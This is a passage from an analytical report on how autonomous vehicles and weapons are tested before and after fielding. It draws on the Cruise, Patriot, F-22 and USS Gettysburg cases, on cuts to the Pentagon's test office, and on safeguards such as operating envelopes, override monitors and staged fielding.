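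Cruise had little warning from ordinary driving. According to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in over five million miles. Recordings from those miles could provide many examples of pedestrians crossing the road, but probably none of a pedestrian trapped under a car.

Cruise staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was bizarre, but testers could have started a simulation with a person under a stopped car and checked whether the car stayed still, without having to imagine the Nissan. The technical investigators conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman concludes that developers' opinions about which scenarios are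 reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

Simulation was more useful once Cruise knew what to look for. After about three weeks of simulating similar cases and searching old driving data, Cruise estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so the estimate is consistent with what happened. But a tenfold range is wide for a fault the company already understood. A fleet driving a million miles a month would have such a collision anywhere from once every ten months to once every eight years.

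An earlier crash followed the same pattern. A Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus at about 10 miles an hour because its software was predicting the bus's movement from the front section, which it could no longer see. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* attributes the crash to "a unique combination of specific parameters", including the vehicles' positions, the car's speed and when the bus slowed down. Simulations after the crash indicated that similar incidents were extremely unlikely. Cruise's simulations may have caught many other faults before they hurt anyone, and outsiders cannot count those. But in these two cases, the simulations were used to estimate how likely a combination was only after a crash had revealed it.

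### Simulators trained on recordings

Developers can also train a neural network on recordings to generate new scenes. This is attractive because nobody can write rules for everything in a camera image, or for all the ways drivers react to one another.

However, a learned simulator can make gaps harder to see. Testers can see when a hand-built simulator includes only one battery. A network trained on recordings of single batteries might generate a convincing scene with two, but leave out the extra identification replies that push the correct reply out of memory. Testers would then count the two-battery condition as covered.

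Developers can check for this by leaving a condition out of the training data. They could train the network without any images of cloudy nights, have it generate some, and compare those with real ones. If the generated images were poor, developers would have little reason to trust the network on conditions that nobody has recorded. Good images would be weaker evidence, because a cloudy night may resemble the training data more closely than a second battery does.

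Evidence that success in simulation carries over to real weapons is encouraging but limited. The X-62A's intercepts with live infrared data suggest that an AI agent can handle at least some of the noise in real sensor data. But eight flights are too few to show that a failure rate measured in simulation also holds in the air. To show that, developers would have to predict the rate from simulation and check it against enough real flights, which is feasible for common failures but not for those that occur one time in 10,000.

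### Software that only the enemy has

Developers can't put an enemy's software into a simulator if they have never seen it. Intelligence may reveal a jammer's power and frequencies, but it is less likely to reveal the rules its software uses to select them. The enemy can also change those rules after the tests, or after seeing the weapon in combat. It is worth having an opposing team invent plausible tactics for the simulator, but if the tests find no failures, that result applies only to those tactics.

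The problem is worse when both sides use automated systems, because each system's actions become the other's inputs. Suppose an enemy jammer increases its power whenever it detects extra radar sweeps, since these suggest that a radar is having trouble identifying something. The invented battery makes extra sweeps when two merged tracks separate. The jammer responds, the battery's software registers heavy jamming, and it cuts its wait from six seconds to two just when the extra time is most needed. Both rules are sensible, and neither side designed the result. A simulator that chose the level of jamming at random for each engagement would produce this combination far too rarely, because it would omit the link between the extra sweeps and the jamming.

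Testers can find such effects when they have all the software involved. Researchers searching for failures in ACAS X, for example, could run a copy of the real system for each aircraft. But enemies will not share their software for joint testing, so their systems may interact for the first time in battle.

The best response is to make the weapon's safety depend less on what the enemy does. For example, a rule that the battery always waits long enough for a correction would stop the planted fault from causing a wrongful launch, however the jammer behaved. But an enemy could exploit the longer wait to get a missile through. The developers can use simulation to estimate how often that would happen.

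### What simulation does better than live trials

Live trials also leave conditions out, so these limits are not a reason to rely on them instead. The F-35's open-air tests had no access to the newest enemy weapons. Trey Rawls, head of the Air Force's operational test centre, called the JSE "the only place" for complex testing in a secure and realistic environment, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AFOTEC finalizes JSE accreditation*. He had an interest in promoting it, but the basic argument is strong, because a potential enemy can watch aircraft over an open range and learn their tactics, whereas a simulator can keep those tactics secret.

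Simulation is also much safer and cheaper. A live test of the invented battery, even with its launcher disabled, would require pilots to fly repeatedly under heavy jamming, close enough together for the radar to merge their tracks. In a simulator, testers can run this scenario thousands of times overnight. They can also replay an engagement with only one condition changed, which is almost impossible with real aircraft and weather.

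How accurate a simulator has to be depends on what the developers use it for. If the simulator produces a wrongful launch, they can try to reproduce it on the real battery, and if they can't, they have wasted a few days on a false alarm. A rough simulator is therefore acceptable for finding faults. The developers can't check a clean run this way, because there is no launch to reproduce. If they want to count 30,000 clean runs towards their claim, an assessor should ask for the validation results, a list of the conditions the simulator leaves out, and evidence of how often those conditions will occur in use.

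## What operational testing has caught and missed

Operational testing uses the real weapon, so it can expose faults that a simulator leaves out. But trials are few because each one needs ships, aircraft, targets and crews. Test results also can't prevent an accident unless somebody acts on them. Before several of the best-documented accidents, people had found a contributing fault, but nobody had fixed it.

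### How an operational test works

Congress created DOT&E, the office of the Pentagon's test director, in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had worked badly in combat or in tests. The Navy's upgrades to Aegis, the combat system that controls the radars and missiles on its cruisers and destroyers, show the usual steps of a test:

1. The Navy writes a master plan, which sets out the test programme and the ships, targets and other resources it needs. The director approves it.
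2. The Navy's operational test force writes a detailed plan for each test, which the director also approves.
3. A ship's crew operates the system in the trial, and the director's staff observe.
4. The director reports on whether the system does its job in combat, whether it is reliable and usable enough, and whether it can survive attacks, including cyber attacks. If the Navy deploys an upgrade before testing ends, the director can issue an early report on the evidence so far.

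The detailed reports are often classified, but the office has also published unclassified summaries every year. They show how little testing even an important system gets. The fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* describes tests of one upgrade on four ships. The fiscal 2024 edition adds two ships, and the fiscal 2025 edition adds a seventh, tested in March 2025. The seven ships ran three versions of the software. A hardware failure on one ship limited testers to data on reliability and usability, and mechanical and electrical problems on another cut the test short.

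After all this, the director still had too little data to judge whether the upgrade as a whole was effective. The Navy had expected to finish testing by the end of 2024, but the date has slipped to fiscal 2027, and ships running the software have already gone to war.

If each of the seven tests had produced 20 independent engagement decisions without an error, and the differences between versions didn't matter, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 2.1%. That is more than 200 times the limit that the invented battery's developers claim. As with the F-35's simulated trials, a good test report is therefore not evidence that a failure is rare.

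Tests can also be easier than combat. *Machine Failing* describes a 1988 audit of Aegis trials at sea. In those trials, threats could come only from a predictable area, and crews could tell a test was about to start when aircraft left the area. A crew that knows when and where to expect an attack is less likely to mistake an airliner or a friendly jet for an attacker.

### Defects that tests have exposed

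Operational testing is much better at finding common defects than at measuring rare ones. The director's report for fiscal 2019 listed 873 unresolved deficiencies in the F-35, 13 of them in the most serious category. Engineers were repairing old problems, but testers kept finding new ones, so the total fell only slightly. Such a count helps the people making repairs, but it gives little indication of how many defects remain undiscovered.

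Testers have also found many cyber vulnerabilities. In October 2018 the GAO reported that, between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers had routinely found serious ones in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested. In one case, two testers gained access to a system within an hour and full control within a day. The GAO thought the known vulnerabilities were probably only a fraction of the total, because testers had not examined every programme or imitated every kind of attacker. Programmes did not always fix the vulnerabilities that testers found, and one had corrected only one of the 20 identified in an earlier assessment.

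Trials of autonomous boats in 2025 exposed faults more like the invented battery's. Reuters reported in August that one boat stalled during a Navy test off California and another ran into it, rode up over its deck and fell back into the water. In an earlier test, a boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that more than a dozen boats had failed in a separate Navy exercise that May, and that sailors had warned of a risk to life. Anduril, which supplied software for that exercise, replied that such setbacks were a normal part of development.

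Anduril's reply is reasonable up to a point, since trials are meant to expose faults before a war. But the trials found these faults because the faults occurred often enough to appear in a few test runs.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But the batteries also shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot destroyed the battery, without casualties.

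The error rate depends on what one counts. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory says 18% of engagements were friendly fire, which matches two out of 11. *Machine Failing* gives 25% by including the F-16 incident. But coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights past some 60 Patriot units, and the Board estimates that the units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even with only one million chances, the two wrongful launches would be a rate of one in 500,000.

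The lower figure is more comparable with the claim made for the invented battery, because it includes the occasions on which the system correctly held fire. The comparison also shows that the claim is weak, since a battery that only just met the developers' limit of 1 in 10,000 would cause about 100 unintended engagements in a war with a million such decisions. To show in advance that the rate was below 1 in 500,000, the Army would have needed about 1.5 million failure-free tests, more than any operational test could have provided.

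Testers and crews had nevertheless found some of the causes separately, because these were much more common than the accidents:

- The electronic system that identified friendly aircraft performed "very poorly", in the Board's words, and had done so in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had ever mustered enough support for a robust repair.
- The software classified the Tornado as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. Operational testing had revealed that Patriot could make this mistake, according to *Machine Failing*, but nobody corrected it or included it in operators' training.
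- Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust it. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

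The loss of the F/A-18 also involved an interaction between batteries. When several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Each radar could pass its own tests, because a radar working alone would not produce the false track. One variant of the invented battery's fault is very similar, since it also needs an identical battery nearby.

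The Army may never have tested batteries as close together as it deployed them, but the Board did not say so in its public summary, and its full report is classified. Such a test would be difficult because few armies could fly enough aircraft for it. In its fiscal 2005 assessment, DOT&E said that evaluating a whole Patriot battalion required simulators that feed realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, into the real equipment.

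The Board recommended repairing the identification system, improving data sharing between air-defence systems and giving operators more control. It also suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would help even if the identification system failed in an unforeseen way.

### The F-22 at the date line

In 2007, the computers of eight F-22 fighters shut down at the international date line, and the pilots followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. Engineers reportedly fixed the software within about two days. The repair was quick because the cause was simple, and a simulated flight across the line would probably have revealed it.

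This was the F-22's first deployment to the Pacific, so none of its pilots could have encountered the fault before. No amount of flying over the United States would have exposed it. To find it, testers needed to vary longitude and date together, which they could have done cheaply on the ground if they had thought of it.

### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed an F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which summarises the Navy's investigation.

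The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on the same investigation and describes how many things were going wrong at once:

- Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been dropping out for weeks. On the night itself it failed for about three hours in the evening.
- The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft failed intermittently and in several ways. Sometimes it displayed old information, and sometimes it did not match its data with tracks from another network.
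- One of the ship's helicopters was landing, so the crew had reduced radar coverage until shortly before the launches.
- The radar plane overhead had problems with its own radar.
- Yemen's Houthi rebels, whom the strike group had attacked that day, responded with drones and missiles earlier than the crew expected.

Commanders had reassigned some strike jets to air defence, and people on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship first labelled the two F/A-18s "unknown", and its crew then mistook them for cruise missiles. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but almost five minutes passed before the strike group's watch captain gave any order to hold or cease fire.

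Two of these conditions, a degraded data link and an intermittent identification signal, are also part of the invented battery's planted fault. As in the battery, both systems were partly working, which was worse than an obvious failure. The investigators found that people had a "false belief" that the systems were working properly. Unlike the battery, the Gettysburg fired because its captain decided to. The investigators judged that decision wrong given the information available to him, and the Navy removed him from command in January 2025.

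The Navy's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group and a failure by the cruiser's crew to challenge mistakes. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The summary doesn't mention software, but a Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships "across the board". Another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis.

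Testers had used the Gettysburg itself in August and September 2023 for simulated engagements against crewed aircraft. DOT&E's summary for that year reported unstable software in the Aegis display system and radar, and warned that testing might be inadequate because the upgrade had no approved master plan. The director approved one in September 2024, the month the strike group deployed.

Testing was also behind on the other network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which combines radar and identification data from several ships and aircraft into one set of tracks. The investigators found that the Gettysburg's identification data sometimes did not match these tracks. Yet DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* reports that the Navy conducted no operational test of CEC on Aegis ships in the year to September 2024. In a test on a different class of destroyer, a supporting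 unit broke down, so testers couldn't evaluate how the network distributed data.

Three months after the shootdown, another cruiser, the Chosin, ran tracking exercises with a destroyer over CEC, which revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the network. DOT&E doesn't say whether these were the same problems found on the Gettysburg. The exercises suggest that a similar one before the deployment could have revealed something useful.

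### Never tested, not noticed or not fixed

A fault can survive a test programme because testers never create the conditions that trigger it, because they create those conditions but don't notice the fault, or because they find the fault and nobody fixes it.

| Fault | Classification | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot identified friendly aircraft poorly | Found in exercises and not fixed | High |
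| Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a radar-homing missile | Found in operational testing and not fixed | High |
| Patriot radars close together produced false missile tracks | Never tested | Moderate, because the detailed test record is not public |
| F-22 computers shut down at the date line | Never tested | High |
| Gettysburg's identification system and data link kept failing | Found at sea and not fixed | High |
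| Aegis ships shared a software fault affecting identification | Either never tested or not noticed | Low |

Each classification needs a different remedy. More tests of the same kind would not have helped the F-22, and no extra test was needed to learn that Patriot's identification system was poor. Faults that a test triggers but nobody notices call for a better test oracle. If testers on the Gettysburg in 2023 recorded only whether the ship tracked and engaged its targets, they could have missed a moment when identification data failed to match a track. The public reports don't show what the testers recorded.

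The table does not measure how often each problem occurs, because outsiders hear about a fault mainly when it causes a dramatic accident and the military publishes an investigation. If testers found 95 of every 100 dangerous faults and engineers fixed 94 of those, the public would learn mostly about the remaining six, and testing would look much worse than it was. But the table also omits missed faults that have never been triggered, and it may omit others that caused accidents that remain secret or that nobody traced to software.

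The published cases probably also exaggerate the share of faults that somebody had found beforehand, because investigators can find an ignored warning in a memo or test report, but there is no record of a test that nobody thought of. Investigators also work backwards from a known accident, so a warning that was one of hundreds at the time can look obvious afterwards.

### Whether procurement explains accidents better than complexity

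In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the way militaries buy software explains these accidents better than complexity does. He mainly criticizes the usual "waterfall" model, in which users try a system only near the end of development. He traces accidents to three consequences of this model: confusing displays, weaknesses that an experienced user could have pointed out, and known problems that nobody repairs because it is too late.

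Ding's earliest case involves the Aegis system on the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the developer, RCA, had argued fiercely for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He lost, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings taken at different times. Jaffe says that the Navy's review of the written requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours.

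For contrast, Ding describes the planning software used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force software team had developed it in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When demand overloaded it during the airlift, the team made several repairs within 12 hours.

Ding's argument is convincing for faults that people found but did not fix. It explains Patriot's identification problems better than complexity alone, which cannot account for them because the fault was neither hidden nor surprising. Ding also chose accidents that other writers had blamed on complexity or poor training, which makes them a reasonably hard test of his theory.

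Ding's theory is weaker as a general explanation. All three of his accidents involve systems developed in the traditional way, but so do many systems that have not had such accidents, and he does not compare accident rates. His one example of success is a 17-day operation involving planning software, where a mistake was less likely to kill anyone directly. Ding acknowledges that limit and accepts that the false tracks from neighbouring Patriot radars fit normal accident theory. The F-22 fault doesn't fit his theory well either, because no pilot had yet flown the aircraft across the date line, so none could have reported the problem.

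The Gettysburg shootdown happened after Ding published his article, so it is a useful further test of his argument. It partly supports him, because crews knew that equipment was failing and the information did not reach people who could act on it. But much of that failure was inside the Navy, not between the Navy and its contractors. The Navy's own account, which emphasizes training and teamwork, fits the high-reliability school, and the way small faults accumulated that night looks a lot like Perrow's description of Three Mile Island.

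Ding and Perrow largely address different questions. Complexity, Perrow's subject, helps to explain why software contains dangerous combinations that nobody has listed, while procurement, Ding's subject, helps to explain why some of them remain after people have found them. An assessor has to deal with both problems, but known faults are easier to check. A programme should be able to list every fault seen in tests, exercises and use, what was done about each one, and who accepted the risk of leaving it unfixed.

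Frequent releases in response to users also weaken the evidence from earlier tests with each release. The developers of the invented battery could use short release cycles early on, then freeze the software for the final series of failure-free tests.

### Cuts to the test director's office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the test director's office. The Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says that an internal review found redundant and non-essential functions not required by law, and that these functions slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

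Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's testing office had 94 staff and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* points out that Hegseth's order also ended the office's use of contractors, who had filled gaps in the staff's expertise.

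Congress made the Pentagon's test office independent because the services, which run the tests, want their own programmes to succeed. There is still a case for reducing the office somewhat, because having a second set of officials review every plan can delay a weapon, and troops who need it may die without it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous" in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

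GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) provides the best evidence of the effect. Its figures for authorised civilian posts show a partial recovery.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
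| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had about half its earlier civilian posts. Cyber assessment had almost recovered, but land warfare had only about a quarter of its former posts. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO says several factors contributed to this drop, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it.

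A letter of 12 August 2026 from members of the two armed services committees (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) quotes more of the GAO's findings. Some remaining officials had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. For about two months, staff lacked access to the central store of test data, which a contractor managed. The GAO concluded that the changes increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". As of February 2026, the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route, and the GAO was concerned that the services might use that route to avoid operational testing.

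This is good evidence that the office can do less, but it doesn't show that any particular weapon has reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. Evidence of such a fault could take years to appear, and a smaller office would be less likely to produce it. The Patriot case suggests that restoring the staff would not be enough, because testers had found one of that system's most dangerous mistakes and the Army fielded the system anyway.

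If the invented battery is not among the 173 programmes, anyone assessing it may have to rely on the service that wants to buy it.

Outsiders have also lost a source of evidence. According to the letter, all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the office's website by 31 July 2026. Its signatories asked the Pentagon to restore them and explain the removal. The public learned from those reports that Aegis had unstable software more than a year before the Gettysburg fired on its own side's aircraft.

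## Deciding whether to field a system with untested interactions

Every complex weapon reaches the field with some interactions untested. A rule requiring every interaction to be tested would ban nearly all modern weapons, including those already defending ships and bases, so officials have to decide how much untested behaviour to accept. They can start by writing down what the tests left out, then limit the damage an unknown interaction could do, field the weapon in stages, monitor it and retest it after changes.

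### Writing down what the tests left out

Suppose the invented battery's developers have run a three-way covering array and 30,000 failure-free simulated decisions without finding the planted fault. They can still list what they have not tested and, for each gap, name a measure that would contain a failure there.

| Untested (invented) | Measure that limits the harm | How the measure could fail |
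|---|---|---|
| Most combinations of four or more listed conditions | A separate monitor that can block a launch | Jamming blinds the monitor as well |
| More than eight days without a restart | Autonomous mode switches off a day after each restart | It switches off during an attack |
| Other batteries nearby | Crews may use autonomous mode only where no other battery is in range | A unit moves without telling anyone |
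| Jammers whose software nobody has seen | A limit on the number of launches | The enemy uses up the limit with decoys |

Many of these measures can come from an STPA, which identifies what each command must never do. The list fails if officials start signing it as a standard form without reading it. It also can't include a gap nobody has noticed, so some measures have to protect against unknown faults.

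### A narrow operating envelope

An operating envelope is the stated set of conditions within which a crew may use a system. If the developers ruled out half the values of ten of the battery's 20 conditions, they would cut the number of combinations from 1.1 trillion to 1.1 billion. This could protect against a fault even if the developers didn't know what it was. If a hidden fault needed five particular values, and any five were equally likely, there would be about a 78% chance that the envelope excluded at least one of them.

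An envelope that lists permitted conditions excludes all others, including dangerous ones that nobody has thought of, which a list of forbidden conditions would miss. For example, a permit for "one battery, connected only to the equipment used in the tests, with no other battery in range" rules out the six-condition variant of the fault, even if whoever wrote it was only describing the test site.

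*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article on the ethics of developing such weapons, points out that AI systems tend to be brittle. They work badly outside the circumstances they were built for, and operators may find it hard to tell when this is happening. Software can't check a condition that it has no sensor for, even though it can check its own running time. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, similarly argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that people can control a military AI system only if they understand its operating boundaries.

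A narrow envelope can also make a weapon useless when the crew most needs it. If the battery's envelope excluded heavy jamming, the enemy who jams in half of all engagements could keep autonomous mode off in those engagements. Commanders under attack would be tempted to ignore the envelope and would then lose its protection.

### Limits on time, area and shots

Suppose the battery's true error rate is 1 in 100,000 decisions, ten times better than its developers claim. An army's 20 batteries would make 200,000 decisions in 200 days of war, and the army should expect two wrongful firings. The chance of none would be about 14%.

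The harm also depends on whether more wrongful launches follow the first. The conditions that caused the first may still hold when the next friendly aircraft arrives, as they did on the Gettysburg, which fired at two jets and targeted a third. In the table, an "event" is a first wrongful launch and any others caused by the same conditions.

| Error rate (invented) | Most launches per event | Expected events in 200,000 decisions | Expected wrongful launches, at worst |
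|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 in 400,000 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |

Requiring the operator to renew permission after every two launches would therefore reduce the harm as much as cutting the error rate to a quarter. This rule takes a few lines of code, whereas demonstrating the lower error rate would take about 1.2 million error-free tests.

One drawback of the rule is that an operator facing 12 incoming missiles would have to renew permission five times. The rule also applies to each battery separately. All 20 batteries run the same software, so if one raid triggered the fault in all of them, they could still launch 40 missiles in total. The army would need a second rule that suspends autonomous mode everywhere after one suspected wrongful launch, and that order might have to travel over the same degraded links that helped to cause the fault.

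Time limits reduce the number of decisions the software makes alone. If permission for autonomous mode lapses after an hour, someone has to consider whether the attack is still under way, though crews may start renewing it out of habit. Area limits, such as a corridor where the battery may never fire, protect friendly aircraft even when identification fails. This protection fails if a damaged aircraft strays from the corridor or an enemy learns the corridor's location.

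### A monitor that can override the software

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed a design called Simplex for systems whose main software is too complicated to verify. It has three parts: the complex controller, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch that gives control to the simple one before the system reaches a state it could not recover from. Engineers can upgrade the complex controller without losing the evidence for the other two parts.

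The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on the F-16 in 2014, works in a similar way, with the pilot as the complex controller. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path if it began to pull up, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could recover, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn and was diving at over 600 knots. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin credit it with saving more than ten pilots.

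This is strong evidence, because an unconscious pilot diving at the ground would almost certainly have died. But the system's task is easier than a weapon monitor's would be, because the ground doesn't move, pulling up is nearly always safe, and the danger is simple to define. Even so, the system depends on its map and its estimate of the aircraft's position, and does nothing to prevent collisions with other aircraft.

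The invented battery could have a monitor with a single rule, which blocks any launch if a valid friendly identification reply has come from the target's direction in the past 30 seconds, regardless of who requested the reply. The monitor would use one clock and would not match replies to tracks. It would block the launch caused by the planted fault if even one reply got through in that time. It would also block the launch in the six-condition variant, because the extra replies that fill the main software's memory come from the same friendly fighter and would trigger the rule.

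The monitor would fail if the fighter's transponder were silent for 30 seconds. An enemy could exploit the rule by flying in line with a friendly aircraft. If the monitor wrongly blocked one justified launch in 50, 20 of every 1,000 attackers the battery should have engaged would get through unless the operator stepped in. If the monitor and the main software used the same antenna, jamming could make both fail together. The monitor also has to stay simple, because if developers kept adding exceptions to reduce false alarms, they could end up with a second program as hard to verify as the first.

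### Pauses that loosen the coupling

A pause gives corrections time to arrive and people time to intervene, but a faster target travels further in that time. The planted fault's correction needs two extra seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers half a kilometre and a missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers two kilometres. The battery could therefore wait longer for slow targets than for fast ones.

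The software would have to decide whether to pause based on the target's measured speed instead of its own label, since Patriot's software labelled a Tornado jet as a missile. A pause would also achieve nothing if people reacted as slowly as they did on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown.

### Fielding in stages

*Just preparation for war* recommends two kinds of gradual fielding, both from a 2021 report by Wojton and colleagues. In "graded autonomy", a military slowly lets a system do riskier tasks without supervision, as hospitals do with junior doctors. In "limited capability fielding", the military at first enables only some of the system's functions and keeps testing the rest.

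The hypothetical battery could start in a shadow mode, in which the software records what it would have done while an operator makes every decision. In wartime, 20 batteries would record 30,000 of the software's decisions in a month, against the real enemy and with no risk of the software wrongly launching a missile. These decisions would not be fully independent, and someone would have to find out afterwards which aircraft had been friendly. Shadow mode also can't reveal an interaction that starts with a launch, such as the battery's own missile confusing its radar.

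Next, the army could allow autonomous mode on only two batteries. If the true error rate against the heavy jammer were 1 in 5,000, two batteries would have a wrongful firing about every 50 days, and 20 would have one about every five days. If the army then needed ten days to recognise the problem and stop using the mode, it would have an average of two more wrongful firings with 20 batteries and 0.2 with two.

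Fielding a system in stages fails when the system advances to the next stage because a scheduled date has arrived, or because it made no errors under easier conditions. For example, if an air-defense battery made 5,000 decisions without error in an area with no friendly aircraft, its operators would still have no evidence of how often it fires on friendly aircraft.

### Monitoring after fielding

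Monitoring works best if it covers conditions and near misses as well as accidents. If a new enemy jams heavily in 50% of engagements instead of the expected 5%, a battery making 50 decisions a day would record about 25 heavily jammed ones on the first day, rather than two or three. At an error rate of 1 in 5,000 decisions, the battery would take 100 days on average to produce its first wrongful launch. The developers could also record every genuine identification reply that the software discards. Such a discard requires only three of the five conditions to coincide, so it should give an earlier warning than a launch would.

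The Government Accountability Office's survey of ten military AI projects suggests that the Pentagon has not always arranged for this. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, says the department reported 378 uses of AI as of February, and that those it examined included automatic target recognition. Most of the surveyed projects reported at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the department's principles, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

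But KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, and that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The three projects may still have monitoring plans, and ten hand-picked cases can't show how common this is among all 378. Still, a programme has to build data recording into a weapon before fielding it, so an official who doesn't know about monitoring by then has probably left it too late.

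Military Times reports that the office responsible for guidance on these questions had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete in April. A council meant to resolve such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

Data can prevent an accident only if someone has the authority to act on it. The battery's developers could agree in advance to suspend autonomous mode after any wrongful launch, or after a set number of discarded replies, until they find the cause. Without such a rule, repeated warnings can go unaddressed, as they did with Patriot's identification system.

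### Retesting after changes

The Pentagon's directive requires testing after software changes, but a weapon's surroundings can change too. *Just preparation for war* recommends repeating some tests when a system moves to a new environment, and deciding when changes have effectively produced a new weapon. The battery should be retested when a second battery arrives or the enemy introduces a new jammer, even if nobody has touched the code. Retesting fails when changes come faster than the tests can be completed. The best protection is to keep the monitor and the shot limit on separate hardware that updates can't alter, so that some of the test evidence still applies after each update.

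### Interim approvals and reused results

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 puts some of these decisions under time pressure. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk. If they reject a request, they must send a signed explanation to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If they don't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. ExecutiveGov adds that when one part of the military has cleared a component, configuration or test result, others facing the same threat must use the existing documents to speed up their approvals.

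The corrected copy issued in November mostly changed which lawyers handle the reviews, according to Vincent. It also told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

Counting delay as a risk is right in principle, and the memo's interim approvals could work as a form of staged fielding because they can carry conditions and time limits. But the memo creates pressure only to approve, since officials must sign an explanation if they refuse a system but can point to the tests if they approve one that fails. An interim approval can also become permanent if officials keep renewing it without new evidence.

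Reusing results saves time when testing how well a component works by itself. If the Army has already measured a radar's range properly, the Navy has little reason to measure it again. But a base that combines five separately cleared systems has 26 combinations of two or more systems that the separate tests never covered. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, bars repeat safety reviews only for the same "system, configuration and use case". A neighbouring battery would therefore justify a new review if "configuration" includes the other equipment on the base, but not if it means only the weapon's own settings.

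The memo also makes the task force a repository for hazard assessments. If bases reported interactions to it, one base could learn from another's near miss. According to the announcement, the memo does not change the rules on operational use or allow compromises on safety.

### Project Agincourt

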